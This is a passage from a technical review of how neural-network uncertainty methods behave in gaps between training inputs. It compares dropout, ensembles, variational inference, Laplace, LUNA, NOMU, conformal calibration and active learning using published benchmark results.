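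For mean-field distributions, the proof builds a network whose second hidden layer has two units:

1. Make the weights in the first two layers almost certain, so that both units compute nearly fixed functions of the input.
2. Let one unit output g(x), shifted up so that it is never negative, and the other output √h(x).
3. Give the first unit an output weight of almost exactly 1, and let the output bias undo the shift.
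4. Give the second unit an output weight with mean 0 and variance 1.

The second unit then leaves the average prediction unchanged but adds a variance of h(x), which can be arbitrarily large in a gap. The theorem covers only the mean and variance at each input separately. In this construction, a single random weight controls all the uncertainty, so every sampled function deviates from the mean in the same pattern, scaled up or down. The exact posterior would let the function deviate upwards in one gap and downwards in another.

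To confirm the difference between one and two hidden layers, Foong, Burt and colleagues trained networks with 50 units per layer to match a target variance that rises in a gap. Ordinary training has no such target. Networks with two hidden layers matched the target, while those with one gave too little variance near the origin and too much further out.

### Why training doesn't find it

Ordinary training gives different results. Foong, Burt and colleagues applied mean-field inference and dropout to networks of up to ten hidden layers, using the two-cluster dataset on which Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the infinitely wide network had nearly agreed. At 300 points along the line through both clusters, they divided the infinitely wide network's standard deviation by each approximation's. A ratio of 1 means agreement, and a ratio of 10 means the approximation is ten times too confident.

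The ratio was often around 10 between the clusters for both methods, so the approximations were far too certain where they had no data. It was below 1 at the clusters, which means they were too uncertain there. Deeper networks did no better. A prior with smaller weights reduced the overconfidence between the clusters but worsened the underconfidence at the data, especially in deep networks.

In another experiment, the researchers tested whether training simply fails to find a good solution. They first fitted the mean and variance of networks with two hidden layers to a Gaussian process that was uncertain in the gap. They then gradually replaced this target with the usual objective, and finished with 100,000 iterations on that objective alone. The uncertainty in the gap disappeared again. This suggests that the objective is at least part of the cause, since it led training away from a solution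 with the right uncertainty.

A likely reason is the penalty in the variational objective, which measures how far the distribution over the weights is from the prior. The construction in Theorem 3 requires the weights in the first two layers to be nearly certain. Narrowing one weight's standard deviation to a thousandth of its prior value adds about 6.4 units of log-probability to the penalty. There are 2,500 weights between two hidden layers of 50 units, so narrowing all of them adds about 16,000. The rest of the objective depends only on the fit at the training inputs, so uncertainty in the gap does not offset this penalty.

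The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reference covers only networks with one or two hidden layers. Foong, Burt and colleagues drew 250,000 samples for one layer and a million for two, and had difficulty ensuring that the simulation had converged in larger networks. For deeper networks, the only reference is the infinitely wide network.

### Ensembles and dropout on ten functions

Neither theorem applies to deep ensembles, which have no distribution over weights. But nothing in their training makes the members disagree in a gap either.

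Heiss and colleagues also examined the shape of each method's uncertainty bounds on the ten standard one-dimensional functions mentioned earlier. They did 500 runs per function, each with eight noiseless training inputs at random positions. The bounds from NOMU and the Gaussian process narrowed at the training inputs and widened between them. The other methods' bounds were less predictable.

Dropout gave bands of nearly constant width. They didn't narrow at the training inputs and widened only a little between them. A calculation for one hidden layer shows why narrowing is hard. If 50 active units together contribute a value of 1 to the prediction, switching off 5% of them at random gives the prediction a standard deviation of at least 0.032. This minimum is the same whether or not there is a training example at that input.

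Deep ensembles produced irregular uncertainty bands. On the Levy function, a wavy curve with several local optima, the width varied greatly near −0.75 and at the ends of the domain for no clear reason. Some irregularity is unavoidable in a small ensemble. If the predictions of five members at some input are independent draws from a normal distribution, the measured standard deviation is less than half the true value about 9% of the time and more than one and a half times it about 6% of the time. Larger ensembles reduce this randomness, but they can't help if all the members interpolate in the same way.

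Hyper deep ensembles, whose members also differ in training settings such as the strength of regularisation, ranked last on all ten functions. They sometimes had high uncertainty at training inputs and none in the gaps between them.

Ordinary deep ensembles scored well despite their irregular shapes. They ranked first or tied for first by negative log-likelihood on six of the ten functions, and third on the other four. Dropout ranked fourth on seven. These ranks are based on scores averaged over test inputs from the whole domain, so an ensemble can rank first while being overconfident in some gaps.

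### Neural linear models

A neural linear model is an ordinary network with a Bayesian output layer. To build one, you train the whole network in the usual way, then use the last hidden layer as fixed features for exact Bayesian linear regression. The output weights can be correlated, so the convexity argument doesn't apply. The exact regression on the sine data was a neural linear model, and it did become uncertain in the gap.

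The result isn't reliable, however. *Learned Uncertainty-Aware (LUNA) Bases for Bayesian Regression using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks* (Thakur, Lorsung and colleagues, 2020) explains that the model can be uncertain in a gap only if its features allow functions that agree at the data and differ in the gap, and that ordinary training does nothing to encourage such features. In the earlier regression example, the unknown bend was the feature x² − 1, which is zero at both training inputs, so learning it wouldn't improve the fit, and a penalty on the weights discourages it. Without this feature, the model is as confident in the gap as a straight-line model.

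Thakur and colleagues show this on data from a cubic curve with a gap. When they trained the features without a weight penalty, functions drawn from the model's prior varied widely in the gap. With a strong penalty, the functions hardly varied there, and the model became overconfident. The average test log-likelihood, for which higher is better, was −2.587 without the penalty and −2.581 with it. A developer who chose the penalty by this score would pick the overconfident model, because the test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs and none lie in the gap.

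Removing the penalty doesn't completely solve the problem. With many features, most of the networks that fit the data best can express uncertainty in the gap, but with few features, most still can't. Developers often end up with few features because they choose the smallest number that gives a good test score.

As a remedy, Thakur and colleagues propose LUNA, which trains the features to support several different functions at once. It attaches auxiliary linear outputs to these features. The loss combines each output's error on the training data with a penalty on pairs of outputs whose slopes point in similar directions. The outputs therefore have to agree at the data while changing in different ways around them. After training, LUNA discards the auxiliary outputs and applies Bayesian linear regression to the features.

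On the cubic data, LUNA's uncertainty in the gap resembled that of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and a Gaussian process. The standard neural linear model, dropout, and an ensemble with each member trained on a random resample of the data greatly underestimated the uncertainty there.

In a second, more direct test of the features, the true function had an unexpected wiggle inside the gap, and the researchers refit only the last layer, this time with data from the gap. The new data were easy to fit with LUNA's features but hard to fit with the standard model's, even when there were many of them. The standard features had evidently ruled out the true function. LUNA's user still has to decide how strongly to reward diversity, much as NOMU's user has to set the strength of its out-of-sample term.

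### Newer evidence

Recent comparisons have mostly tested regions outside the data rather than gaps. In 2025, Grogan and colleagues compared neural methods with Gaussian processes on a formula for turbulent flow. The formula's two inputs describe how strongly the fluid is strained and how fast it rotates. In one test, the methods trained on 80,000 points from the whole input plane. In two others, they trained on only one side of a boundary in the plane and predicted on both sides.

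With training data from the whole plane, the exact Gaussian process had about one-twentieth the average error of the best neural method, an ensemble of 40 networks. When the training data left out one side of the plane, every method did poorly on that side. Uncertainty generally rose with the error, but in one of the two splits the ensemble and a variational method were overconfident. The variational method used a full covariance over the weights, so modeling correlations between weights doesn't by itself guarantee enough uncertainty outside the data.

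The ensemble nevertheless had the best negative log-likelihood in both splits, although the exact Gaussian process predicted more accurately. In one split, the largest errors were not at the inputs furthest from the training data. The ensemble's uncertainty matched these errors better than the other methods' uncertainty, which mostly increased with distance. Dropout had by far the worst scores. The researchers set the dropout rate to only 0.1%, which probably explains much of its overconfidence, since switching off so few units barely changes the output.

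These splits test extrapolation, because the missing side lay beyond a single boundary. The exact Gaussian process showed small peaks of uncertainty inside the region with training data, which is the nearest thing to evidence about gaps. Grogan and colleagues suspect that overfitting caused these peaks, because the true outputs are fairly smooth there.

In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Blaser and Buanes (2025) tested six classification methods on two overlapping classes spread around the origin in two dimensions. The four neural methods were dropout, two kinds of ensemble, and evidential deep learning, in which a single network outputs a distribution over the class probabilities. The other two were a Gaussian process and a Dirichlet process mixture, which models the density of each class. All six gave reasonably accurate probabilities where data were plentiful. Towards the edges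 of the data, the Gaussian process and the mixture became more uncertain, while the uncertainty of the neural methods with ReLU units stayed flat or fell. Much further out, nearly all of the neural methods had uncertainty close to zero.

This fits the theorem by Hein and colleagues, which doesn't cover gaps. The more relevant result for gaps is that the uncertainty from all six methods roughly followed √(q(1 − q)), where q is the predicted probability of a class. It was therefore highest where the predicted label was most in doubt, whether or not data were scarce. If the same relation holds in gaps, these methods will give high uncertainty between clusters of different classes and little between clusters of the same class.

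The hole in the title of *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (Fellaji and Pennerath, 2024) is a region of low values in a chart of average model uncertainty against network size and number of training images, not a gap between inputs. Fellaji and Pennerath expected uncertainty to be highest for large networks with few training images, since many different functions then fit the data. On CIFAR10, a dataset of small photographs, ensembles and dropout both had low uncertainty in that case. Uncertainty was sometimes even lower for images from an unrelated dataset than for ordinary test images.

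This could still affect gaps, because if the members of an ensemble of large networks hardly disagree anywhere, they will hardly disagree in a gap. But Fellaji and Pennerath studied image classifiers and didn't test whether the same collapse occurs between clusters of inputs in regression.

### Prior-fitted networks

A prior-fitted network, such as TabPFN for tabular data, learns to predict held-out outputs in a very large number of synthetic datasets generated from a prior. To make a prediction for a real problem, the user includes that problem's whole training set in the network's input, without any further training.

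The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the held-out output. The exact Bayesian prediction under the prior gives the lowest possible average loss over the synthetic datasets. A perfectly trained network would therefore be as uncertain in a gap as that prediction is.

The guarantee depends on how well the synthetic datasets cover the kinds of data the network will be used on. If each has 100 inputs drawn uniformly from an interval, practically none will have a gap covering 30% of the interval. A real dataset with a gap that wide would be unlike anything the network was trained on, so the network's predictions in the gap would depend on how it generalises to a new kind of dataset. Developers could reduce this risk by deleting whole regions from some of the synthetic datasets and training the network to make predictions in those regions.

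### Results by method

| Method | Does uncertainty rise in gaps? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Yes | Sine and two-cluster data, with one or two hidden layers (Foong, Li and colleagues; Foong, Burt and colleagues); cubic data (Thakur and colleagues) |
| Linearised Laplace | Yes with tanh units; erratic with ReLU units | Sine data (Foong, Li and colleagues) |
| Full-covariance variational inference | Yes, but slightly too uncertain at the data | Sine data (Foong, Li and colleagues) |
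| Mean-field variational inference | Hardly; with more layers it could, but training doesn't achieve it | Theorems 1 and 3, two-cluster data (Foong, Burt and colleagues) |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Hardly; never above both edges of the gap with one hidden layer | Theorem 2 (Foong, Burt and colleagues); ten functions (Heiss and colleagues) |
| Deep ensembles | Often, but irregularly | Ten functions (Heiss and colleagues); too little on cubic data with resampling (Thakur and colleagues) |
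| Hyper deep ensembles | Unreliably, sometimes not at all | Ten functions (Heiss and colleagues) |
| Neural linear model | Only if the features allow it, which a weight penalty discourages | Sine data (Foong, Li and colleagues); cubic data (Thakur and colleagues) |
| Neural linear model with LUNA | Yes | Cubic data (Thakur and colleagues) |
| NOMU | Yes, by design | Ten functions (Heiss and colleagues) |
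| Prior-fitted networks | As much as the prior requires, if the synthetic datasets contain similar gaps | Follows from the training loss |

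## How can uncertainty in a gap be tested and calibrated?

Many of the failures described so far came from synthetic problems, where researchers chose the true function and could check a prediction at any input. With real data, developers usually set aside a random part of the dataset, often 10%, and score the model's predictions on it. A random split can't reveal failures inside a hole in the support, because the dataset contains no examples from the hole.

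A random split also almost never creates a wide gap. If a region contains five examples and each has a 10% chance of going into the test set, only one split in 100,000 will leave the region with no training examples. Random test inputs that fall in sampling gaps mostly fall in narrow ones. With 1,000 uniformly distributed training inputs, on average less than 1% of test inputs land in the widest gap. A method can therefore be badly overconfident in wide gaps and still get an excellent test score.

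*'In-Between' Uncertainty*, by Foong and colleagues, describes a puzzle that fits this explanation. Mean-field variational inference did well on random splits of the UCI datasets, a standard collection of real regression problems, but poorly on tasks where a model makes a series of decisions and has to recognise what it doesn't know.

### Gap splits

Foong and colleagues therefore built the gap splits described earlier. Each split holds out the middle third of the examples along one input variable, so a dataset with eight variables gives eight splits. A tenth of the remaining examples are used as a validation set to choose settings such as the learning rate. A satisfactory method should do well on random splits and avoid disastrous scores on gap splits.

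The table gives the average negative log-likelihood for networks with one hidden layer of 50 units. Lower scores are better, and the ranges are one standard error. The "single network" has no distribution over its weights, so its intervals reflect only the estimated noise.

| Method | Power, random | Power, gap | Energy, random | Energy, gap | Naval, random | Naval, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
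| Single network (ReLU) | 2.82 | 2.84 | 1.02 | 68 ± 39 | −5.75 | 886 ± 188 |
| Mean-field variational inference (ReLU) | 2.82 | 2.88 | 0.75 | 42 ± 24 | −6.04 | 1,962 ± 448 |
| Full-covariance variational inference (tanh) | 2.88 | 2.88 | 1.76 | 9.2 ± 4.2 | −3.37 | −2.18 ± 0.13 |
| Linearised Laplace (tanh) | 2.83 | 2.89 | 0.82 | 6.5 ± 2.8 | −6.40 | 15.7 ± 4.3 |
| Laplace without linearisation (tanh) | 3.41 | 3.45 | 2.77 | 14 ± 7 | −3.19 | −2.20 ± 0.14 |

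A gap split can expose overconfidence only if the predictions in the gap are wrong. On the Power dataset, the networks interpolate well across the missing third, so even the single network scores nearly the same as on random splits. Foong and colleagues found the single network competitive on the gap splits of the Protein and Wine datasets too.

Mean-field inference's predictions are very wrong on the gap splits of Energy and Naval. For a normal predictive distribution, a score of 1,962 corresponds to a typical error of about 63 predicted standard deviations. Naval's random splits did not reveal this problem, as mean-field inference had one of the better scores on them. When Foong and colleagues left out Energy and Naval, mean-field inference and linearised Laplace performed about equally well on the gap splits.

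They conclude that only linearised Laplace did well on the random splits without failing catastrophically on the gap splits. That is fair relative to the other methods, but linearised Laplace's score on Naval still worsened by 22 units, so it gave the true outputs in the gap nearly 4 billion times less density, as a geometric average.

Heiss and colleagues later ran NOMU on the same splits and compared it with published scores for linearised Laplace and for neural linear models with and without tuned settings. The ranges in this table are 95% intervals, so they are about twice as wide as standard errors.

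| Dataset (gap splits) | NOMU | Linearised Laplace | Neural linear, tuned | Neural linear, untuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 3.38 ± 0.08 | 3.53 ± 0.13 | 3.72 ± 0.11 | 3.89 ± 0.21 |
| Yacht | 2.15 ± 0.30 | 1.33 ± 0.29 | 1.72 ± 0.33 | 1.44 ± 0.21 |
| Energy | 3.7 ± 1.6 | 6.5 ± 5.5 | 3.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 2.0 |
| Naval | 31.8 ± 28.0 | 15.7 ± 8.3 | 1.2 ± 1.6 | 1.5 ± 1.6 |

NOMU's score on Naval could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 60, so the data don't establish that it did worse than linearised Laplace there. On Energy, all four intervals overlap. Each average covers only one split per input variable, and one or two splits with terrible scores can dominate it. Publishing the score for each split would be more informative.

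Even so, the Naval result shows that a loss designed to produce good uncertainty does not guarantee it. NOMU had scored −5.63 on Naval's random splits, and its settings for the gap splits already favoured more uncertainty away from the data. The neural linear models did much better, although such models were overconfident in the gap of the cubic curve discussed earlier. Linearised Laplace had the best average on six of the nine datasets, and Heiss and colleagues agree that it tends to capture uncertainty in these large gaps best.

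### Why test inputs should also come from outside the gap

Heiss and colleagues object that gap splits take test inputs only from the gap, so the score can't show whether uncertainty is low near training inputs, or whether it rises in the smaller gaps elsewhere in the data. They propose mixed test sets, which also include some examples from outside the large gap, and used such a split in their solar irradiance experiment.

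A method that reports high uncertainty everywhere can benefit from the weakness described above. Suppose prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 near the data and 1 in the gap. The table gives the expected negative log-likelihoods of three methods that make the same predictions but report different uncertainties.

| Reported standard deviation | Gap inputs only | Inputs near the data only | Half of each |
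|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 near the data, 1 in the gap (correct) | 1.42 | −0.88 | 0.27 |
| 1 everywhere | 1.42 | 0.92 | 1.17 |
| 0.1 everywhere | 48.6 | −0.88 | 23.9 |

Testing only in the gap can't distinguish the correct method from one that reports an uncertainty of 1 everywhere, and testing only near the data can't distinguish it from one that reports 0.1 everywhere. A test that includes points from both regions ranks the correct method first.

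Something similar seems to have happened on Naval. Laplace without linearisation had the best gap score in the comparison by Foong and colleagues, −2.20, but on random splits it gave the true outputs about one twenty-fifth of the density that linearised Laplace did. Its success in the gap was probably due largely to wide intervals everywhere. Those intervals didn't reliably prevent bad scores, since the same method with two hidden layers scored 52 on the Naval gap.

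The average score over a mixed test set depends on how many inputs come from the gap. If 5% do, the method that reports 1 everywhere scores 0.95 and the one that reports 0.1 everywhere scores 1.59, so the two scores are much closer than in the even mixture. It is therefore better to report separate scores for the gap and for the region near the data, and to choose the proportions for the average to match where people will use the model.

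Even a mixed test covers only artificial gaps, where somebody measured the outputs and then hid them from the model. Applying the result to a real gap requires assuming that the function behaves similarly there.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

Log-likelihood scores the prediction and the whole interval together. Other tests check whether a method assigns more uncertainty to the right inputs, but researchers define "right" in different ways. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these definitions, and the choice of definition matters for gaps.

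In out-of-distribution detection, a method should be more uncertain about inputs from a foreign distribution than about familiar ones. The best score for this task is the ratio of the foreign distribution's density to the familiar distribution's density at the input. This ratio depends only on how the inputs are distributed, so it is unaffected by the function being learned or the quality of the predictions.

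Paplhám and colleagues prefer to test whether uncertainty identifies the inputs with high *regret*, the expected loss of a model's prediction minus that of the best possible prediction. With squared error, the regret at x is (f̂(x) − f(x))², where f is the true function. To score a method, they accept the inputs with the lowest uncertainty, average the regret over them, and repeat this for every possible share of accepted inputs.

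A one-dimensional regression problem illustrates how the best uncertainty score depends on its purpose. The function oscillates quickly in one stretch, training inputs are sparse in another, and a third is very noisy. The best score for out-of-distribution detection flags the sparse stretch, the best score for regret flags the inputs where the fitted function is wrong, and the best score for total error flags the noisy stretch.

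The straight-line model from earlier predicted about 1 at 0, the middle of its gap. The regret there is 1 if the true function is x², but close to zero if the true function is flat. A detection test that treats the gap as out-of-distribution would reward high uncertainty at 0 in both cases, while a regret test would reward it only when the function is x².

Regret is closer to what a user of the predictions cares about, but a single gap gives only weak evidence about it because the prediction can be right by luck. For example, the Gaussian process with training inputs at −2 and 2 had zero regret at 0, even though its high uncertainty there was justified. A fair regret test has to average over many gaps or many functions.

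Regret is also hard to measure with real data, because a single noisy output doesn't reveal the best possible prediction. Paplhám and colleagues therefore used image datasets that several people had labelled, such as CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 labels for each of 10,000 photographs. They ranked 14 uncertainty methods by their performance on each task and compared the rankings, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

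On CIFAR-10H, the regret ranking had a correlation of 0.18 with the ranking from detecting similar foreign images, 0.04 with the ranking from detecting very different ones, and 0.18 with the ranking from active learning, where uncertainty determines which examples to label next. But it had a correlation of 0.96 with the ranking from selective prediction, where the model declines to answer when its total uncertainty is high. Two training runs with different random seeds gave regret rankings with a correlation of 0.93, so chance doesn't explain the disagreements.

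Agreement with detection was better, at 0.64 and 0.47, on APPA-REAL, a dataset of faces with several age estimates each. These benchmarks don't create gaps in the training data, so only the one-dimensional example is direct evidence about gaps. They do show that a method's rank in foreign-image detection is poor evidence that its uncertainty will identify wrong predictions.

### A constant fitted near the data

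Many methods get the pattern of uncertainty roughly right but not its size. Heiss and colleagues distinguish *relative* uncertainty, how much more uncertain a model is at one input than at another, from *absolute* uncertainty, the width of the interval. The absolute size depends on the scale of the prior, which people rarely know, so Heiss and colleagues multiply the reported standard deviation by a calibration constant c, fitted on validation data.

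For normal predictive distributions, the constant with the best log-likelihood is

c = √(average of (error / reported standard deviation)²).

One way to calibrate a model's uncertainty is to multiply every reported standard deviation by a constant c, fitted on validation data. If errors are typically twice the reported standard deviation, c is 2. If all the validation inputs lie near the training data, c corrects the standard deviations there, but the same factor is also applied in the gap, where it may be wrong.

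| Reported uncertainty near the data | Reported uncertainty in the gap | Fitted c | Width of gap intervals after calibration | Coverage of a 95% interval in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the correct value | Half the correct value | 2 | Correct | 95% |
| Half the correct value | Correct | 2 | Twice the correct width | 99.99% |
| Correct | Half the correct value | 1 | Half the correct width | 67% |
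| Twice the correct value | Half the correct value | 0.5 | A quarter of the correct width | 38% |

In the second row, calibration damages intervals that were correct. In the last row, it makes an overconfident method even more overconfident in the gap. Coverage near the data is 95% in every row, so an ordinary validation set would not reveal these problems.

Adding a few gap examples to the validation set doesn't solve this, because a single constant still scales every interval by the same factor. In the third row, if 10% of the validation inputs came from the gap, the constant would rise to 1.14. The intervals near the data would then be 14% too wide, while those in the gap would still be 43% too narrow.

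The gap-split scores for NOMU have the same problem. The validation examples came from the outer two thirds of each dataset, so Heiss and colleagues fitted the constant without any data from the gap. A poor score could mean either that the uncertainty had the wrong pattern or that the constant suited the outer data but not the gap.

### Conformal prediction and its average guarantee

Conformal prediction also adjusts intervals using held-out data, but with a guarantee about coverage. *CLEAR* (Azizi, Bodik and colleagues, 2025) describes the common "split" version. Let α be the share of outputs that the intervals may miss, such as 10%.

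1. Train the model on one part of the data and construct a provisional interval for every input.
2. For each of n separate calibration examples, calculate how much the interval would have to widen to contain the output. The amount is negative if there is room to spare.
3. Find the smallest widening that covers at least (1 − α)(n + 1) of the calibration outputs, rounded up, and apply it to every new interval.

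With 99 calibration examples and a target of 90%, the widening has to cover 90 of them. A new example from the same distribution also needs some amount of widening, and that amount is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 amounts, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The guarantee therefore holds even if the model is poor and the noise has an unusual distribution.

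Overall coverage is an average over inputs. If 2% of inputs fall in a region where the intervals never contain the output, 91.8% coverage elsewhere is enough to reach 90% overall. A wide gap between training inputs can be such a region.

The guarantee doesn't apply in a hole in the support, because it assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration inputs. Suppose the intervals cover 90% of outputs in the support but only 20% in a hole. If a tenth of future inputs fall in the hole, overall coverage is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 20% = 83%. If three tenths do, it is 69%. The calibration data are the same in both cases, and would be the same if coverage in the hole were zero.

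It would be better to guarantee 90% coverage at every input separately. But Azizi and colleagues cite work by Lei and Wasserman (2014) and by Barber and colleagues (2020) showing that, with finite data, any method offering this guarantee for every possible distribution would have to return infinitely wide intervals.

If a neighbourhood is so small that the dataset almost certainly contains no examples from it, raising every output there by a million almost certainly leaves the dataset unchanged. The method then returns the same interval, which has to cover the outputs both before and after the change. The increase could have been any number, so no finite interval is wide enough. In a hole, the same argument works for a neighbourhood of any size.

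A useful guarantee in a gap therefore requires an assumption about the function. The process engineer knows that the output never decreases, which is enough, and knowing the function's maximum slope would also be enough.

### What weighting can repair

If future inputs follow a known distribution that differs from the calibration distribution, we can correct for the difference by weighting the calibration examples. Each example's weight is the density of the future distribution at its input divided by the density of the calibration distribution there. This restores the average guarantee for future inputs, as long as the output depends on the input in the same way under both distributions.

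Suppose a thin stretch contains 1% of the calibration inputs but will receive 10% of future inputs. Each calibration example from the stretch gets a weight of 10, and each of the others a weight of about 0.91. With 1,000 calibration examples, only ten come from the stretch, and they carry a tenth of the total weight. By a standard formula, the weighted sample is about as informative as 550 equally weighted examples, so the widening is less precise.

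Weighting relies on fewer examples as the stretch gets emptier. If only one of the 1,000 calibration examples comes from it, that example has a weight of 100. The procedure also has to reserve a share of the total weight for the new example, whose required widening is unknown and might be infinite. In the ordinary version this share is 1/(n + 1), but for a new input in this stretch it is 100/1,100, or 9%. That is just below the 10% that the intervals may miss, so the interval is still finite but must be wide enough to have covered the one calibration example from the stretch.

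In a hole, the calibration density is zero, so there are no examples to weight. The new input then gets all the weight, and the method returns an infinite interval, which is sure to contain the true value but is useless. Capping the weight makes the interval finite but loses the guarantee.

Even where weighting works, it guarantees coverage only on average over the target distribution, so coverage could still be much lower where training inputs are sparse than elsewhere.

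### Separate constants for noise and model uncertainty

Azizi and colleagues try to get closer to the right coverage at each input by calibrating data noise and model uncertainty separately. Their interval extends from the prediction by

γ₁ · (estimated noise width) + γ₂ · (estimated model uncertainty width).

For each ratio γ₂/γ₁ in a list, the method sets γ₁ with the conformal procedure. It then keeps the ratio that best balances interval width and coverage on validation data. On 17 real datasets, the resulting intervals kept the intended coverage and were on average 28.3% and 17.5% narrower than those of two baselines that each used one kind of uncertainty.

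A second constant lets the intervals widen in a gap without widening much near the data. But the validation data can determine it only if they include inputs with different proportions of noise and model uncertainty. Suppose the noise width is 1 everywhere, and the model uncertainty width is 0.05 at every validation input and 1 in the gap. Setting γ₁ = 1 and γ₂ = 1 gives a total width of 1.05 at the validation inputs and 2 in the gap. Setting γ₁ = 0.9 and γ₂ = 3 also gives 1.05 at the validation inputs, but 3.9 in the gap. The two settings therefore fit the validation data equally well.

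Azizi and colleagues prove that their intervals approach the right coverage at any fixed input as the data grow, if enough of the underlying models converge to the true function there. In a gap, whether they converge again depends on an assumption about the function. Their synthetic experiments measure coverage at increasing distances from the centre of a normal distribution, so they test sparse outer regions rather than gaps.

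*JUCAL* applies the same idea to ensembles of classifiers. Heiss and colleagues transform each member's logit as follows:

new logit = (average logit + c₂ · (member's logit − average logit)) / c₁.

Dividing the logits by c₁ makes every ensemble member less confident if c₁ is above 1. The constant c₂ increases or reduces the disagreement between members without changing their average logit. JUCAL then converts the new logits into probabilities and averages them. It searches a grid for the pair of constants with the highest log-likelihood on calibration data.

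The table shows the effect of c₂ = 3 and c₁ = 1 on two ensembles of two members each. The members nearly agree at an input near the data but disagree in a gap.

| Input | Original logits | Average probability | New logits | New average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the data | 3.0 and 3.2 | 95.7% | 2.8 and 3.4 | 95.5% |
| In the gap | 4 and 8 | 99.1% | 0 and 12 | 75.0% |

Before calibration, the ensemble was more confident in the gap than near the data. The usual correction, temperature scaling of the averaged probabilities, uses one constant, so it can't reverse that order. JUCAL can make the ensemble less confident in the gap than near the data, while hardly changing the prediction near the data.

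Lower confidence in the gap isn't always better. If the gap lies between two clusters of heated components that all failed, 99.1% confidence is closer to the truth than 75%. JUCAL assumes that the ensemble's disagreement is wrong by the same factor in the gap as at the calibration inputs. It also can't help if the ensemble members agree by chance, since multiplying a disagreement of zero leaves it at zero.

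Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on six text-classification tasks, each with the full training data and with a tenth of it. The ensembles combined 5 or 50 fine-tuned language models. JUCAL reduced the negative log-likelihood by up to 15% compared with other calibration methods. It also reduced by up to 20% the number of labels needed to include the true one with high confidence. In many cases, a calibrated ensemble of 5 did better than a temperature-scaled ensemble of 50.

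With 50 models, estimated model uncertainty was lower on all six tasks when the models had the full training data, while estimated noise did not consistently decline. One would expect this if the two constants adjust the intended quantities. But the calibration and test examples came from random splits, so these scores don't show whether c₂ would be right in a gap.

To check with gap splits, a developer could hide several stretches of data of different widths, retrain the model without them, and fit one constant to the hidden examples and another to ordinary validation examples. If the two constants are similar, the developer has some reason to use the ordinary one in a real gap of comparable width. If they differ, the constant from the hidden stretches is the better choice, although it would still be too small if the function is rougher in the real gap than in the hidden stretches.

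## Should active learning sample the gap?

In active learning, an algorithm chooses which inputs somebody should label, usually because labels are expensive. It fits a model to a few labelled examples, picks the input whose label seems most useful, obtains that label, refits the model and repeats. Bayesian optimisation uses the same loop to find the input with the highest output in as few evaluations as possible.

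The simplest rule in active learning is to query the input with the most uncertain prediction. When the goal is to maximise the output, a common rule is to query the input with the highest upper bound, f̂(x) + c · σ(x). If the model is overconfident in a gap, the first rule collects no data there, and the second can miss a maximum inside it.

### Fifty queries on the Naval data

Foong, Burt and colleagues tested active learning on Naval, the dataset with the worst gap-split scores for mean-field variational inference. It has 11,934 examples and 14 input variables, but the inputs vary mostly along one direction, so many of them lie roughly between others.

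The researchers labelled five random inputs and kept the rest as a pool of candidates. At each step they trained the model from scratch and labelled the pool input with the largest predictive variance. After 50 queries they measured the root-mean-square error on held-out examples and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. As a baseline, they trained each model on randomly chosen inputs. The Gaussian process in the table is the infinitely wide version of each network.

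| Method | Selection | 1 hidden layer | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Active | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Gaussian process | Random | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field inference | Active | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Mean-field inference | Random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| MC dropout | Active | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| MC dropout | Random | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

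Because the data are normalised, predicting the average everywhere would give an error near 1. With one hidden layer, mean-field inference did barely better than that on actively selected examples, but its error was 0.15 on random ones. For the Gaussian process, active selection cut the error to about a third of what random selection gave.

The Naval inputs form clusters, and the inputs within each cluster are roughly the same distance from the centre of the data. The Gaussian process sampled every cluster, mostly at its corners. Mean-field inference with one hidden layer never sampled many of the clusters, including all those nearest the centre, and oversampled the outer ones. After 50 queries, it was still most confident about central clusters it had never sampled and least confident about outer clusters it had sampled many times. The theorem that limits mean-field uncertainty between clusters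 predicts this kind of behaviour.

Dropout failed differently, because its uncertainty didn't fall around the labelled inputs and active learning kept choosing others close to them. Foong and colleagues cite a related observation by Osband and colleagues (2018) that duplicating every training example leaves dropout's predictive distribution unchanged. Active learning with dropout did sometimes sample clusters near the centre, even though dropout's variance is convex in networks with one hidden layer. Foong and colleagues suggest that the variance may have its minimum away from the centre or may form a long valley.

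With more layers, active selection stopped harming mean-field inference, partly because the error from random selection rose from 0.15 to 0.32. The deeper mean-field networks still sampled too much from the outer clusters. Across both approximations, active selection clearly helped only with three-layer dropout, where it reduced the error by about 10%.

Foong and colleagues chose the Naval dataset because they had already seen active learning fail on it, so their study doesn't show how common such failures are. Earlier studies often found that active learning with approximate Bayesian networks beat random selection. The Naval study is better evidence about the cause, because exact inference in the infinitely wide version of the model did very well on the same task. This suggests that the approximations caused the failure, rather than the model.

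### How an optimiser gets stuck

Optimisers do worst when uncertainty stays high at inputs they have already evaluated. Suppose the highest output so far is 0.8, at input A, and the model predicts 0.5 in the middle of a gap. If the standard deviation is 0.2 everywhere and c is 2, the upper bounds are 1.2 at A and 0.9 in the gap, so the optimiser evaluates A again. Without noise, the second evaluation gives the same output, so the model doesn't change and the optimiser keeps choosing A. If the standard deviation at A were zero, as it should be, the bounds would be 0.8 and 0.9, and the optimiser would evaluate the gap.

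Heiss and colleagues often saw neural networks predict the highest value either exactly at the best input found so far or at the boundary of the domain. In one of their one-dimensional examples, dropout's uncertainty is nearly constant, so the optimiser would make every new evaluation at an input already in the training data.

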